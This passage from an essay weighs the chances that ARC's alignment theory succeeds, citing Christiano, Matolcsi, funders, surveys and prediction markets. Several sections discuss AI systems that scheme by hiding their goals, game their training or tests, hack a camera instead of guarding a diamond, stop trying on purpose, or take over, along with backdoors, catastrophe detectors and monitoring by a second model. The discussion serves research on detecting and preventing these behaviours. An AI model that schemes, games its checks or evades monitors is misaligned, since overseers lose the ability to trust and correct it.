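| A way to find the structure that training adds and turn it into advice | No non-trivial case fully understood |
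| A way to handle real-world data | Little work so far, but definite technical questions |
| A precise description of what counts as good behaviour | The most neglected part, in Winer's view |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | No precise conjecture, and mostly on hold |

Even the first ingredient is incomplete. According to AIcrowd, which runs machine learning contests, ARC's methods beat sampling when the networks are wide but break down as more layers are added. In 2026 the two organisations opened a public contest to improve on these methods. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes. The blogger jamesrahenry writes that contestants in the first main round get the weights of a random network with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and have to predict the average output of each neuron in the last layer on a computing budget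 too small for brute-force sampling.

One entrant asked for a version of the contest with trained networks. ARC is betting that it can learn to handle random networks first and then adapt the methods. This order makes some sense, since an estimator that fails on 32 random layers is unlikely to work on 32 layers structured by training. But success in the contest would provide little evidence about the second row of the table, which contains the main difficulty.

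*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a separate set of test cases for trained networks. It contains models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), each trained on a simple algorithmic task such as finding the second-largest number in a list. For ARC, explaining a model means deriving its performance from its weights. The largest model that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and ARC only partly understood one with 432. A model with a trillion parameters is about 30 billion times as large as the 32-parameter one.

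The size gap matters less than whether one method works on many small models, because ARC wants an automatic method that handles larger models by using more computing power. So far ARC has no method that works on many small models. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one reader reported that a tool they had built derived the 432-parameter model's accuracy, 95.3%, from its weights and also worked on several related tasks. The code is private, so others can't easily check the result. Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone" for ARC.

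Researchers also don't know what form the advice about a trained network should take. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely describe the finished network, but anyone using this very short description would have to repeat the whole training run. Perhaps the best advice is a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run. Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked, and says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

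ARC wants to collect the advice during training because the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from reading the code than from running it. If training could hide a network's workings that well, nobody could recover them afterwards. Someone who recorded each piece of structure as it formed would have a better chance.

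Winer argues that ARC can learn about the world from samples and still insist on deriving a model's behaviour from its weights. ARC needs real-world data because reasoning alone can't reveal, for example, how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. Using this data seems to conflict with ARC's rule against trusting samples, but Winer answers that training has adjusted the model's weights to make it look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nobody has adjusted the world in that way (unless someone has poisoned the data).

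### What the 10% covers

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano states three conditions for ARC's most ambitious goals. All of them have to hold before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete:

- ARC can find explanations for the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work for models trained on real-world data, where they have to separate what a model has learned about its environment from how its internal machinery works.
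- The explanations lead to estimates of the quality ARC is aiming for, including answers to questions that sampling can't settle but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

Christiano's 10% estimate is much more specific than his earlier ones, and it has a deadline. If each of its three conditions were equally likely to be met given the ones before it, each would have about a 46% chance, because 0.46³ is roughly 0.1. So someone could give each step nearly even odds and still arrive at 10%.

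The first of Christiano's two bets is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He considers this very likely, because researchers have nearly always managed to explain surprising behaviour in systems such as simulated billiard balls and search algorithms. Neural networks are the obvious exception. Christiano can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple type of maths problem by running it, but he can't derive the rate from how the model works. ARC hypothesises that networks are more complicated than the other cases but not different in kind.

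He gives less than even odds to the second bet, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of patterns by hand and reliably explained them the same way. Gradient descent now finds much more complex patterns, and ARC hopes it can find their explanations as well. The history of mathematics only modestly supports this hope, because people tend to notice patterns they are equipped to understand, whereas gradient descent keeps whatever improves the score.

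If the first bet has a 90% chance of being true and the second 40% (both numbers are invented), the chance that both are true is 36%. A 10% chance of success then implies that, if the method is possible, ARC has about a 28% chance of finding it and getting it working on real models before the deadline. That seems high for an organisation that understands a 32-parameter model, though much less so if AI systems end up doing most of the work.

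The three conditions could be met without companies using the method or anyone defining good behaviour. Christiano is confident that success would cut takeover risk by a lot, though some ways to fail could remain.

He also sees a significant probability that, if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6–12 months. Finding out early would reduce the time lost, because the researchers could move to something else. The estimate should also rise as time passes without ARC finding a fatal problem. Suppose a doomed programme has a 40% chance of being exposed within a year, and a sound one is never rejected by mistake. After a year without such a discovery, 10% should rise to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 16%. If ARC does find a fatal problem, the estimate should fall to nearly zero.

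### From the chance of success to the fall in risk

Christiano's example of a fall in takeover risk from 20% to 19.6% depends on how far ARC's work over the next few years raises its chance of success. He gives no figure for that, but it is possible to calculate how large the rise would have to be:

| If success lowered a 20% risk to | Points of risk removed | Rise in the chance of success needed to cut risk by 0.4 points |
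|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 | 8 points |
| 10% | 10 | 4 points |
| 5% | 15 | 2.7 points |

If success halved the risk, the work would need to raise the chance of success by four percentage points, for instance from 6% to 10%. The required rise is actually a little smaller because Christiano's figure also includes smaller benefits. A four-point rise is plausible if few other people would do this work, and Christiano thinks the field undervalues it. The top row is much harder to believe, because it implies that almost all of ARC's 10% depends on the next few years of its own work.

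Christiano compares ARC with other projects of similar size. If ten of them each had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. This calculation requires independence, but he worries that most current research on how models generalise depends on the same hope. The hope is that developers can adjust details of the training process to steer a capable model away from gaming its training (doing whatever scores best, even if its designers intended something else). If capable models game their training regardless, all of that research fails together. He says ARC's methods would probably still work in that case.

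### Matolcsi's estimate of roughly zero

David Matolcsi, a theorist at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is the only critic to put a clear number on the agenda's chance of success. He left because he had become very sceptical. In 2025 he wrote a series of posts about the obstacles, and ARC announced the series on its own blog. He reported that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, while he gave them about 0%.

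Matolcsi was nervous about sounding overconfident, but he based his estimate only on his own arguments. He thought the stakes were so high that if he raised the number out of modesty alone, even a small probability would oblige him to go back to work at ARC. Dewey, by contrast, kept his 2017 estimate for MIRI at 10% partly out of respect for the people who disagreed with him. If Matolcsi gave his former colleagues a one in ten chance of being right, and took their estimate as 15%, he would arrive at 1.5%. His zero is better read as a judgment of the arguments than as odds at which he would bet.

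He thought ARC had a decent chance of stumbling on a useful technique along the way, but he doubted the plan as a whole. He compared it to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool, another planning the roads in New York, and nobody knowing what the middle would look like. He also admitted that he had never managed to describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu, so he may have missed some of their answers.

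Part of his doubt concerned the no-coincidence principle. ARC's researchers examined many famous theorems and found a simple reason for most of them, but they couldn't find one for the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which every pair of rows agrees in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true. ARC is committed to thinking that it is false or has a simple explanation nobody has noticed, and Matolcsi found this an awkward foundation for an alignment plan. One unexplained case doesn't refute the principle, but it is a reason to rate the first bet somewhat below "very likely".

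### Facts that have no explanation

Matolcsi thought the project was most likely to fail over what ARC calls empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data. Nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But if the method allows brute facts too easily, it could also treat "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as one, and so miss a model that behaves well only as a strategy.

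One of ARC's researchers replied in 2025 that the best case for the work was a more limited goal, a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, and that this would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this framework would have to deal with brute facts. After talking to colleagues, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid them, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data, but still thought it would be easier to work out explanations first.

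Christiano replied to Matolcsi's post after returning to ARC. He said that in 2025 ARC expected to accept even some logical facts without explanation, such as the fact that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was worrying because it left no clear reason not to accept the model's honesty without explanation too. ARC now intends to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. For example, it should be able to derive how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out many games.

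ARC now limits brute facts to facts about the outside world, and its method is supposed to prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a network, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should pass over it. This is a good answer to Matolcsi's example, but ARC can't test it until it can explain networks in closed settings with no outside data, which it hasn't managed yet.

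### Where to spend the effort

Matolcsi also objected that searching for explanations could take too much computation. Suppose a model encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the connection between them. Both facts affect its behaviour. A program looking for better explanations might score higher by deriving both from gravity, and could use up its compute budget rediscovering Newton's physics before it reached the part of the network that produces plans to deceive people.

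ARC had hoped to direct the search with a "catastrophe detector", a slower, trusted AI that would examine each proposed action at length. The explanation would then only have to cover why the detector rarely raises an alarm. Matolcsi said that ARC had no plan for working backwards from the detector to the relevant parts of the network.

In the 2026 design, according to Christiano, the search no longer has to rank facts by importance. ARC imagines a family of estimators, written roughly as

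G_m(X | π)

where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the amount of computing power available. For a network with a trillion parameters, π would also have about a trillion. ARC would learn it during training, to make sense of the network as a whole. The endless unimportant details stay out of π, and an estimator with a larger m works them out when they are needed. A very specific question may need some extra advice, roughly as long as the question itself.

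One sceptic had argued that ordinary training solves a similar problem by favouring simple models, but that simplicity doesn't rule out scheming (an AI hiding its real goals until it can act on them). Explanations would have to cover scheming reliably even where it makes no difference to performance. The new design addresses this in principle, because π has to capture all the structure the model has learned, including structure that doesn't affect its score. It also requires much more than ARC was attempting in 2025. Christiano accepts that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious, but he thinks they move the difficulty to the early steps and make the rest look more plausible.

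### Explanations that rely on other agents

People often explain events by someone's goals. For example, a shopper expects food on the shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. Matolcsi expected ARC's explanations to need steps like this, but he worried that they could fail to distinguish an AI that guards the diamond from one that hacks the camera. "The camera will show a diamond because a competent AI is trying to make it show one" is true of both. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or designs another AI to do the job.

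Christiano agreed that aligning one AI doesn't guarantee that the next one it builds will be aligned. ARC would help AI researchers the same way it tries to help human ones, by giving them good methods. He describes the agenda as a way to align current kinds of AI systems, not necessarily every later kind.

ARC may also have to watch a network from the beginning of its training, in which case a company still refining a model it built years ago would have to start again to use the method. Matolcsi thought this might be fatal. Under Christiano's post, another reader asked whether the approach would work for AI systems that keep learning after release. Meeting the three conditions wouldn't remove all of these doubts about whether the theory would apply.

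Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail. His estimate therefore applies to the 2025 agenda and predates most of the work on the Matching Sampling Principle. He had already described what would change his mind, saying he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if ARC found one method that explained several different small networks doing different tasks. By that standard, the results so far give him little reason to raise his estimate far above zero.

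### What it would mean for existing methods to break down

ARC is most valuable as a backup, so its value depends on how likely existing methods are to break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Christiano puts that chance at 20–30%. One critic found this number confusing because Christiano had just written that today's systems are not aligned with what people intend. The critic asked how the methods behind those systems could have a 70–80% chance of continuing to work.

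Christiano explained that he considers a method to have broken down when developers can no longer use it to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. This is a much lower standard than alignment, because a model can cheat on its tasks and mislead its users today without the method having broken down.

The critic still thought 20–30% was far too low. He argued that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary training on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that none of the techniques in use has a real chance of scaling. He pointed out that recent cybersecurity incidents had happened at roughly similar rates in all models, although their developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano counts adjusting the training tasks as an existing method, along with training on documents about how a model should behave and using a second model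 to monitor the first. He gave these methods a higher chance of helping than the critic did, but didn't argue the point further. If the critic is right, a backup is worth several times more than Christiano assumes, although ARC's chance of producing one stays the same.

Another commenter saw a contradiction. Christiano thought it fairly likely that existing methods could work and that AI would still take over because people applied them badly, yet his overall probability of takeover was only about 20–30%. Christiano replied that humanity might also avoid a takeover after a breakdown, by finding new methods or by agreeing not to build AI it can't control. With invented numbers, the pieces can fit together like this:

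| Situation | Chance | Chance of takeover in that situation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods break down | 25% | 40% | 10 points |
| Existing methods could work | 75% | 20% | 15 points |
| Total | | | 25% |

In this example, most of the risk comes from the world where existing methods could have worked. A theory that helped only after a breakdown could remove at most 10 of the 25 points. Christiano calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC and thinks that, by default, a technical person should try to reduce the risk in the second row.

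### Whether alignment can be read from a computation

One commenter raised a more basic objection, that alignment may not be found in a model's weights because it is a relation between the model, the people it serves, their intentions and the circumstances. Whether an employee acted as the manager wanted, for example, depends on why the manager made the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether the employee could ask, none of which is in the employee's brain. Similarly, a perfect account of a network's arithmetic wouldn't reveal which of its features matter to people. The commenter accepted that ARC's methods could give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system concealed information or took an irreversible step without permission.

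Someone suggested that ARC might be solving only half the problem, by predicting what a model will do in new situations while leaving open what people should want from it. Winer's overview supports this reading. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to align an AI to. He favours a local, modest approach in which an AI keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions for the user to judge later. The AI would have to make the world better in the user's eventual opinion without manipulating that opinion. ARC has hardly begun working out how to specify this.

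Christiano's replies to other readers suggest how much he thinks ARC can achieve without defining alignment. If a chess program sometimes stopped trying, ARC's estimator would never output the word "trying", but it would give the program a lower chance of winning those games, because the explanation has to include whatever "trying" does to the result. People could similarly ask how likely it is that an incident would look horribly wrong if they investigated it. The probability should jump when a model starts to take over.

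This works only if an investigation would reveal the truth, and an AI that took over completely enough could make sure nothing looked wrong. Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most incriminating moment. He thinks reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what people want from alignment. But he says this is far from foolproof, and that at some point researchers will have to do the philosophical work of referring to the diamond itself rather than just pictures of it. He has ideas about how to do this, but not a complete account.

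One commenter had some evidence that the philosophical problem is also a practical one. He trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise whether a mathematical statement was true. It did well on statements in the format it was trained on but fell almost to chance when the same content appeared in a different format, so it had apparently learned something about the format. The result shows how easily a detector can track something other than what it is supposed to detect. It doesn't count directly against ARC, which refuses to trust a pattern just because it held in a set of examples.

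Another worry was that a model might learn to game the explanation, as models now game tests. Christiano answered that a test can measure only behaviour, and a dishonest model can behave exactly like an honest one during the test. A mechanistic estimate depends on how the model reaches its answers, so it should differ between the two models. ARC would still have to check each proposed method against an imagined AI trying to defeat it.

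Chess may be the first serious test of these ideas. When a reader asked about the small network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions, Christiano said that ARC would first need a way to estimate White's chance of winning under random play more accurately than by sampling games. He considers this problem very tractable. The next step would be to explain the network, which he guessed would be about halfway to explaining a large language model.

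### Changes since the summer of 2026

As of 12 November 2026, the Alignment Research Center had published nothing on its blog since Winer's overview in June, so no post there had filled the gap in the second row of Winer's list. But blog posts don't show everything a research group has found, and Christiano had returned only a few months earlier.

Christiano had planned to make ARC's agenda his main focus for six months, but in September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) also describes him as a director of the company, but the foundation says he is a non-voting observer there. The new role may leave him less time for theory. It might also help a finished method get adopted, which his 10% estimate doesn't cover.

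His view of the deadline has also become more alarming. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at maybe one in three if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of takeover over that year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster in a race at full speed. That estimate is conditional on such a race, so it doesn't contradict the 20% that Christiano used as an example for ARC.

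A one in three chance that the deadline arrives within a year makes the 10% estimate harder to defend. If ARC has almost no chance of finishing that quickly, it would need a 15% chance of success in the remaining two-thirds of cases to keep its overall odds at 10%.

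## What funders, surveys and prediction markets have said since 2020

Christiano and Matolcsi both judged ARC's theory after working on it. People outside ARC and MIRI have mostly judged alignment theory less directly, by funding research, rating it in surveys or betting on it. Only the forecasters gave probabilities, mostly on questions other than whether a theory will succeed.

### MIRI's grant of 2020

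Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,703,750 to MIRI in early 2020. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists the grant at $6,243,750, perhaps because Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, counted only its own share. The larger figure is more than 15 times the $500,000 MIRI received in 2016, and slightly more than MIRI expected to spend in 2020.

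Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI had improved in 2017, but not by enough to explain a fifteenfold increase in funding. In 2020 it still saw the pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and it left the amount to a committee of staff and outside advisers. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that members read material from several organisations and discussed questions such as how much more money each could use. Each member voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. It disbanded the committee in February 2022.

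This average isn't a probability. For example, a committee of two might have $20 million to divide. One member gives MIRI a 10% chance of success but thinks it already has nearly enough money, and votes for $3 million. The other gives it a 2% chance but expects nobody else to pay for the work, and votes for $12 million. The grant is the average, $7.5 million, and the more pessimistic member's vote accounts for most of it.

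Comparing grants across organisations also doesn't show how likely a funder thinks each one's theory is to work. One of Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC was for $265,000, about a twenty-ninth of MIRI's. ARC was a new organisation with very few staff to pay, so the difference does not imply that Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's theory was 29 times as likely to work.

### Working backwards from a grant

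If a funder goes by expected value, making a grant implies that it expects the grant to raise the chance of success by some minimum amount, usually a tiny one. In 2025 Open Philanthropy backed the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin with $1.65 million over three years, according to Good Ventures. If the funder valued a solution to alignment at $1 trillion (an invented figure), the grant would need to raise the chance of a solution by less than two in a million to break even. The real threshold is higher because other safety grants might do more with the same money, but Open Philanthropy hasn't published a comparison with those grants.

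The grant also funds work that would be useful even if no theory of alignment ever worked. Aaronson explained in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that it pays for students and postdocs to study topics such as hidden backdoors in neural networks and how networks behave on unfamiliar data. He also wanted the group to act as a "consulting shop" where alignment researchers could bring theoretical problems. Some of his students were already working closely with ARC, whose research he liked.

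One commenter asked why a proof-based approach would be more useful than what engineers do. Aaronson answered that theorists had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth finding out whether they could help with alignment. He added that he had never been much of a software engineer, so his main alternatives were moral philosophy and political advocacy. This second reason depends on what else he could do, so it is a good reason for him to work on the problem even if the odds of success are poor.

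A harder question was whether alignment theory can make progress before there is a theory of deep learning. Aaronson called the question fair, since experiments had driven most of the recent progress in AI, and he expected theory to play the smaller role in alignment too. But he thought theory could still contribute to several areas, including ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. He also repeated an argument that Ilya Sutskever and others had made when Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022, that trying something and seeing it work is enough for most purposes, but for safety people need to know what they can prove, even if that is much less than what is probably true.

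### Which theory Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy compared different kinds of theory more openly in 2025, when it invited proposals for technical safety research. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, across 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide for applicants, marks its favourite areas and those where it would set a high bar. Theory appears in several places:

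| Research area | Attitude to proposals | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a network's internals | A favourite for applicants with a strong background in theory | Testing may never reach the situations where a model behaves worst |
| How training favours some solutions over others | Interested | Experiments can't search every possible input |
| The nature of agency and intelligence | High bar | Its appeal has exceeded its tractability |
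| New "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence | High bar | Little clear progress so far |

The area at the top comes from ARC's work on low probability estimation. Open Philanthropy preferred proposals that start with events just common enough to measure by brute force. If a model does something once in 100,000 runs, ten million runs would produce about 100 cases, enough to measure the rate to within about 10% and check an estimate derived from the network's internals. If the behaviour happened once in a trillion runs, the same check would take 100 trillion runs, so researchers would have to trust a method that had worked on more common events.

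The funder was most enthusiastic about methods that model the activity inside a network and extrapolate from it. The main alternative is importance sampling, which tries inputs likely to cause a behaviour and then corrects for oversampling them. This fails if the behaviour is so rare, or has such complicated causes, that nobody knows which inputs to try. A modest improvement in either method would be useful even without a general theory of explanation, so the funder's enthusiasm for this area isn't an endorsement of ARC's whole plan.

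Open Philanthropy required theory about training to make realistic assumptions, and required researchers to check that real networks didn't commonly violate them. It thought experiments were the better way to answer questions about current language models wherever possible. But it expected theory to become more necessary as models improve, partly because people may have reason to distrust the models' answers. It wanted theorists to study, among other questions, how likely ordinary training is to produce a model that schemes.

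Open Philanthropy was much less enthusiastic about agent foundations. The guide described progress on agency as historically "extremely difficult and divorced from real-world AI systems", though it partly excused this because the research concerns systems that don't exist yet. It advised anyone who could work on another topic to do so. This advice probably reflects a low estimate of the chance of success, but Open Philanthropy also warned that it might lack the expertise to recognise a useful proposal. It might therefore reject good work as well as bad, so its high bar for funding is weaker evidence against the subject than it appears.

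For moonshots, the funder offered to consider planning grants of three or six months, which would let researchers write up an idea, consult advisers, find co-founders or occasionally run a small pilot. Such a grant can be worthwhile even if the idea will almost certainly fail, because it costs little to find that out.

### Public money in Britain

The British government has been more willing to pay for theory. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies risks from advanced AI, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

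The AI policy publication Transformer counted about $12 million in Open Philanthropy funding for technical alignment and oversight work in 2024, covering experiments as well as theory (*UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*).

Only some of UK AISI's money goes to theory. Its *Our priority research areas* lists subjects roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Most of the theoretical projects have little to do with MIRI's or ARC's programmes. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that should settle on solutions according to a known probability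 distribution, which could make it easier to predict the kind of model that results.

UK AISI assessed each project's feasibility, but also its relevance, its originality and the team's ability to carry it out. It said it had deliberately chosen areas that it thought the field underrated. AISI could have reason to fund such an area and still expect the work to fail, for example if it put the chance of success at 5% and most researchers put it at 1%.

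The fund's future is less certain than it looked in February. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for later in the year, and AISI expected to reopen applications in the summer. AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. This change would be a poor reason to lower an estimate of theory's chances, because funders also change their plans over budgets and staffing.

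Another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also funds agent foundations. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. They include Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, work by an agent-foundations group called Dovetail Research, Francis Rhys Ward's attempt to formalise the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and an application of singular learning theory to AI agents. Their combined budget is at most £7.5 million, compared with the £59 million that ARIA committed to a separate programme, Safeguarded AI. ARIA says only that scientific world-models combined with mathematical proofs "may be the answer" to making AI safe.

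### Surveys of researchers

In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It ran a parallel survey of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has long been interested in risks from AI. These are the two largest recent surveys, with about 375 respondents in total. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results. AE Studio wanted to compare the two groups' demographics, personalities and opinions, not to measure what the wider field expects, so the results describe the people in the field better than the prospects of any one theory.

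Even a survey that asked directly about theory could be biased by who chose to answer. If 20% of all alignment researchers thought theory was promising, and they were three times as likely as the others to respond, they would make up 43% of respondents. That is an error of 23 percentage points, while chance alone would normally shift the result by less than 9 points with 125 respondents. Collecting more answers in the same way wouldn't remove the error from self-selection.

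The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, came closer to the question in May 2025. Its *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure. Each specialist rated only some of the areas. If each had rated 20, for example, an average area would have received about ten ratings, few enough for one or two enthusiasts to change its place in the ranking.

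A tractability rating is closer to a probability than an importance rating is, but it doesn't give the chance that someone completes a theory before transformative AI. An expert might call a problem tractable because another year of work would produce good papers, even if they expect the full solution to take 30 years. Another might call it intractable because they see no sign of steady progress and only a 5% chance of a sudden breakthrough. A funder with a year's budget needs to know about both.

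### Betting on ARC

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price shows roughly how likely they think the event is. Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with a play currency called mana, has a market on the programme that Christiano rejoined. In September 2025, the price on *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* was 26%.

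Only five people had traded, and the amount involved was 51 mana, about a twentieth of what Manifold was offering each newcomer. The 26% is therefore best read as the opinion of a few people who may not have thought about it for long. It also predates the work ARC published in 2026.

The market's author would accept any of the following by 1 January 2027 as a YES:

- The research leads to a scalable and widely applicable way to detect anomalies inside networks or elicit latent knowledge.
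- It produces a method of verifying AI models that is the best available in some important respect.
- ARC finds a successful formalisation, and a large AI lab publicly calls it central to part of its own research.
- The programme itself fails, but work done along the way, or directly inspired by it, leads to a comparable advance.
- Christiano publicly says something to the effect that the research has substantially advanced alignment.

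These conditions are much easier to meet than the three behind Christiano's 10%, so someone could accept both figures without contradicting themselves. But the deadline is stricter, because an advance that becomes clear in 2027 doesn't count. A mathematical success with no direct application to alignment doesn't count either. A detector that works only on toy examples and misses backdoors planted in Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, would also leave the answer at NO.

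With less than a month to go, NO looks more likely. ARC's best results are for networks with random weights, which is close to mathematical success without an application. The most plausible route to YES is probably the verification criterion, if the market's author decides that beating sampling on those networks is important enough. The author promised not to bet because the decision is partly subjective. That removes one conflict of interest, but traders still have to guess how the author will interpret "substantial".

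Another market on ARC's work, Manifold's *Will the problem of heuristic arguments still be an open problem*, has already closed. Traders bet on whether anyone would have found, by 2026, a general rule that accepts good heuristic arguments and rejects spurious ones, with YES meaning that no one had. It resolved YES on 24 January, after Jacob Hilton of ARC confirmed that the problem was still unsolved. Sixteen traders had earlier put the chance of YES at 79%, but one result can't show whether that was a better forecast than 60% or 95%.

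A commenter on the market pointed out that a solution could come in stages. If someone found a rule that worked for finite objects, such as circuits, but didn't extend to claims about infinitely many cases, the commenter would still call the problem open. If someone found a fully general rule that took far too long to run, the commenter would tentatively call the original question answered, although the efficient version, which an alignment method might need, would remain open.

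This makes it harder to judge ARC's prospects from the market. A neural network is a finite circuit, so ARC might need only a fast rule for circuits, and a general but very slow rule would be of little use to it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the problem would count as open if Christiano gave up on it, and a trader replied that it would. ARC had changed its approach by the time the market closed, so the YES resolution shows that the original problem was still open but provides little evidence about the newer work.

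### Betting on latent knowledge

Other traders bet on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem that heuristic arguments were meant to solve. Manifold's *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* had 30 traders and a price of 74% in July 2025. The other 26% is the chance that the market resolves NO, which would happen if researchers found a worst-case solution, if people showed that ELK was easy in practice, or unnecessary, for AI up to at least superhuman level, or if researchers found a much simpler problem to work on instead. If these three outcomes were equally likely, a worst-case solution would have a chance of less than 9%.

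The answer could also be YES even if a theorist succeeded, because the author would still call ELK a major problem if a method existed in theory but was too difficult or expensive to compete with ordinary AI. This market therefore combines two parts of the formula for solving alignment in time, whether a theory is completed and whether it is practical enough to use.

Jacob Pfau, then a doctoral student at New York University, made his own opinion the deciding factor in a market with the same deadline, Manifold's *Will Jacob Pfau think that the Eliciting Latent Knowledge research program*. The outcome depends on whether he thinks the programme has achieved something important. Pfau was working on a benchmark for how hard ELK is in language models, and he warned that a method would very likely not qualify just by beating existing training techniques on it. A refinement of an existing proposal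 would very likely qualify if someone demonstrated that it was enough to solve ELK. "Something important" sounds harder to achieve than the "substantial advance" in the ARC market, so a title's wording is a poor guide to how demanding a question is.

### Forecasts of 1 per cent

The lowest published forecasts come from Metaculus, which combines probabilities that people submit instead of trading. Its question *Will the control problem be solved* is about whether this will happen before "weak" artificial general intelligence is created. In December 2024 the combined forecast of 211 people was 1%, with a range of 1–4%. This group was much larger than the five traders on ARC and far more pessimistic.

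Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* explains that the control problem includes alignment but also other approaches, such as restricting what an AI can do. A theory that solved alignment would be only one way for the question to resolve YES, so anyone who accepts the 1% estimate should put the chance that theory succeeds by the same deadline below 1%.

But "weak" general intelligence should arrive well before the broadly superhuman AI in Christiano's estimate. If the chance of solving the control problem is 1% before weak general intelligence and another 14% between then and broadly superhuman AI, the total is 15%, which is high enough to be consistent with Christiano's 10%. For the two forecasts to fit together in this way, almost all of theory's chance of success has to come after weak general intelligence arrives, when AI systems might be doing much of the research themselves.

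Forecasters were equally doubtful about OpenAI, whose Superalignment project aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI. The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023) set a deadline of 30 June 2027, and in September 2025 the forecast from 215 people was 1%. An announcement is an imperfect measure, since OpenAI could announce a solution that doesn't work and might have no reason to announce one that ARC had found.

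The Manifold market *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* set an easier target. OpenAI only had to announce a breakthrough before 2027 and support it with evidence. The market attracted 163 traders, more than 30 times as many as the one on ARC, and its creator resolved it NO before the deadline.

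## How much time theory needs and how much is left

The chance that alignment theory succeeds in time depends on how long the remaining work will take and how soon advanced AI will arrive. Evidence on both changed quickly in 2026, when AI systems began to prove famous conjectures within weeks of one another and some forecasters moved their dates for superhuman AI years earlier.

### How long conjectures used to stay open

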